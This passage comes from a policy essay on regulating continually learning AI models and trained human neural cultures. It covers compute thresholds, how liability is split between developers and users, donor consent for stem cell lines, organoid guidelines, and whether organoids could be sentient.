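operations. Weekly updates of this size for ten years would come to only about 0.2% of the threshold. A columnist in Mint therefore warns that small models that keep learning could become far more capable than their size suggests without attracting any scrutiny.

Regulators don't have to rely only on the calculation, because the European Commission can also designate a model based on what it can do. But somebody has to notice that the model has improved. For systems that keep learning, regulators could require a new capability test after a set amount of training or time in use. Counting neurons or electrodes would be a poor substitute for testing living tissue, since two cultures of the same size can perform very differently.

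### Who should pay for the harm?

The columnist also worries that, after its safety tests, a model could pick up abilities that no test of the original would reveal. A law firm's model might learn from the firm's cases to find loopholes that criminals could use, and a hospital's model might learn which treatments could kill someone undetected.

He proposes dividing responsibility as the law did with household electricity, where the power company's liability ends at the meter. Developers would have to build safeguards that survive continued learning. Once they had done so, the organisation that uses and trains the model would be strictly liable, meaning it would pay for any harm even if it had been careful.

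There is a good case for making the user organisation strictly liable. It chooses the work from which the model learns, and often no one else can see that work. Strict liability would give the organisation a reason to limit what the model learns and to stop using the model if something looks wrong. Victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness, which could be very difficult after thousands of small updates.

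But the comparison with electricity fails because a household's appliances don't alter the current that arrives at the meter. In a model that keeps learning, the developer's original training and the user's data affect the same weights. Guo and colleagues found that even training on harmless subjects such as medicine can wear down a model's safeguards. If a model trained this way on a hospital's data then gave a patient dangerous advice, the developer would still have supplied safeguards that ordinary use could wear down. Under the proposal, the case would depend on whether the developer had made the safeguards durable enough, and there is no agreed standard for that.

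The user may not control the learning. When Cursor trains its coding model on customers' reactions, Cursor chooses the rewards and decides when to release each version. It is better to hold whoever directs the learning liable, in this case Cursor, than to hold the user liable, because whoever directs the learning can change the result. Testing after release would still be necessary, because a small clinic may not be able to pay for a serious accident and compensation can't undo a death.

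European law already bases responsibility partly on control. Under the AI Act, a company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from December 2026, treats a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control as the manufacturer. The original maker remains liable for defects caused by updates under its control. Courts can also consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale.

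A neural culture can change without anyone directing it. Suppose a customer trains one remotely, a technician feeds it late, and its behavior drifts overnight. It then steers a robot into someone. The customer, the technician's employer and the robot's maker could each blame the others. It may be most practical to make whoever connects the culture to the machine responsible for checking it beforehand.

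### Consent from donors

Laboratories turn donors' skin or blood cells into stem cell lines, which they can keep growing for years and share with other groups. Patel and colleagues warn that some donors may never have heard that their cells could be used in research on organoid intelligence. Someone who gave blood for a study of heart disease might accept drug tests on the resulting neurons but object to a company renting them out to play video games.

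Many donors sign broad consent forms that allow future research of any kind. A company could reasonably argue that these forms cover computing, and that donors don't normally approve each later experiment. It may also be impossible to ask donors again if the laboratory has removed their names. But consent means little if the donor couldn't have imagined the use, and renting out living neurons as computers is very different from what most people think of as medical research.

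Consent is easier to get from new donors, because a laboratory can ask them directly about commercial computing, remote customers and robots. For older cell lines, an ethics committee could check the original consent forms and exclude lines whose donors agreed only to medical research. A right to withdraw also needs clear terms. A laboratory can destroy its frozen cells when a donor changes their mind, but it would have to decide in advance whether to stop cultures that customers are already using. The AI Act doesn't help with donor consent, because its definition of informed consent concerns people who take part in real-world tests of AI systems.

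### Guidelines for organoids

The International Society for Stem Cell Research publishes the main international guidelines. They aren't law, but many institutions and journals expect researchers to follow them. In the 2021 edition, the society found no biological evidence of consciousness or pain in brain organoids that would justify a special ethics review. It also advised researchers to watch for new issues as organoids mature for longer or as laboratories join several together.

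A Harvard group has now kept organoids alive for years, and other teams have connected organoids and trained them. These experiments are the kind of development that the society said to watch for, but they don't show that the 2021 judgement was wrong.

Some proposals set a specific point at which researchers must take more care. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), the philosopher Jonathan Birch suggests treating an organoid as possibly sentient if it has a working brainstem that regulates arousal and produces a sleep-wake cycle. Researchers could check for this, and the cortical cultures and organoids that have learned tasks so far would not meet the criterion. However, the rule assumes that the brainstem is important for experience. If cortex alone could support experience, the rule would miss sentient cortical tissue.

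Patel and colleagues describe a much less demanding framework, under which an organoid that forms memories or responds to its surroundings might have a primitive form of consciousness. But memory and responsiveness are very common. A slime mould gets used to quinine, a gel improves at Pong, and a memristor keeps its settings for months. Anyone who uses this test for organoids has to explain why it doesn't also apply to these systems, or accept that it does.

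Kagan and others at Cortical Labs favour what they call anticipatory governance, in which researchers and ethicists work out their responses before a problem arises. This lets the rules develop with the technology and avoids restrictions based on abilities that tissue doesn't have. But a company that sells the tissue shouldn't decide when a problem has arisen. An independent group would have to define the warning signs and have access to the data.

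### Could the tissue have experiences that matter?

Training a neural culture or throwing it away can wrong it only if it can feel something, in which case its treatment matters for its own sake. The DishBrain paper claimed "sentience" for its cultures, but its definition required only responsiveness, so the claim didn't address whether they could feel anything.

Patel and colleagues note that organoids produce spontaneous activity resembling some patterns in the early human brain, which is one reason for concern. However, recording similar rhythms in both does not show that either rhythm accompanies an experience, and an organoid lacks most of the structures that surround this activity in a developing brain.

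*Brain Organoid Computing* (2025), an overview of the field, cites *The Case Against Organoid Consciousness*, by the philosophers James Croxford and Tim Bayne. They argue that consciousness depends on having a body and on representing the world, and that most organoids have neither sense organs nor any way to act. They conclude that an organoid without a body is not a plausible candidate for consciousness.

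This argument is strong for an organoid that just sits in an incubator. It is weaker for one in a closed loop, which receives information about a task and whose activity affects what happens next. The argument depends on the tissue lacking such a connection, and researchers in this field are providing one. A simulated pole is a very limited substitute for a body, and about eight electrodes carry far less information than an eye. But anyone who relies on this argument should say how much connection would be enough.

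It is also hard to see what evidence could settle whether a culture feels anything. A culture can't report its feelings. If it learned to avoid certain pulses, that wouldn't prove the pulses hurt, since the spike-timing rule could produce the same behaviour without any feeling. The simplicity of present cultures doesn't prove that they feel nothing, because there is no agreed minimum level of complexity for experience.

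The evidence suggests that today's cultures are unlikely to have experiences, and it would be unreasonable to give them the same protection as animals. Some precautions are easy to take, though. Researchers could use no more stimulation than the experiment needs, avoid joining brain regions without a scientific reason, and have someone outside the project review plans for larger or longer-lived tissue. Adding more "punishment" to improve a score would be a bad habit, because if cultures could suffer, nobody knows which pulses would be unpleasant.

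### Medical research or computers?

Some researchers who train organoids don't want to build computers from them. David Haussler, who co-led the pole-balancing study, told UC Santa Cruz that the goal is to advance brain research and treat neurological disease, not to replace robot controllers and other computers with animal brain tissue. He said that doing so "would bring up serious ethical issues", especially with human organoids.

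Kagan defends a wider range of uses. He has said he hopes the CL1 will replace some animal testing, which he considers ethically good. If a culture feels nothing and a mouse can suffer, this is a serious argument for the CL1. It supports using cultures to test drugs, but doesn't by itself justify using them to play games or steer robots. Developers of biological computers also point to neurons' low power consumption and ability to learn from little experience, but the evidence for a practical advantage is still weak.

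The purpose matters most if there is some chance the tissue can have experiences. People who accept animal research usually do so because it might prevent serious illness, and they could accept a small risk to organoids for the same reason. A slightly more efficient robot controller would be a much weaker justification. If there is no such chance, the remaining objections concern donors' wishes and public trust, and good consent could answer many of them.

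Researchers can't keep the two purposes apart by intention alone. The Santa Cruz group has released BrainDance, free software that lets biologists run training experiments without programming a game or the connection to the chip. Ash Robbins, who developed it, says they could do so in minutes. The software will help researchers repeat and check results, but it could also help someone build a controller.

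### What falls between the rules

Suppose a European company buys a stem cell line whose donor gave broad consent in 2010. The company grows neurons from the line, trains them for three months to guide a robot around a warehouse, and rents out the system. Several sets of rules would apply, but each would cover only part of this process.

| Question | AI and product rules | Tissue rules |
|---|---|---|
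| Did the donor agree to this use? | Not covered | Covered, though an old form may be vague |
| Could the robot hurt someone? | Covered, mainly by machinery law | Not covered |
| Has the culture changed since its safety test? | Detailed duties only if the system is high-risk | Not covered |
| What stimulation has the culture received? | No specific duty for a low-risk system | An ethics committee may ask, but usually only for research |
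| Could longer training make its welfare matter? | Not covered | No special review under the 2021 guidelines |

Animal research law wouldn't fill the gap either, because in the EU it protects live vertebrates and cephalopods such as octopuses, not cells in a dish. An ethics committee could approve the cell line without knowing about the robot, and an AI regulator might not ask about the donor when inspecting the company's software.

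Both could do their jobs better if they shared the operator's log for each culture and if that log also listed the cell line, the terms of consent and any machine the culture has controlled.

The law could also require the company to tell both bodies about certain changes. The clearest example is a culture starting to keep a learned skill for days without practice, because this would cast doubt on its earlier safety tests and, on some views, strengthen the case for considering its welfare. At present, a company that saw this happen in a low-risk system would have no clear duty to report it to anyone.
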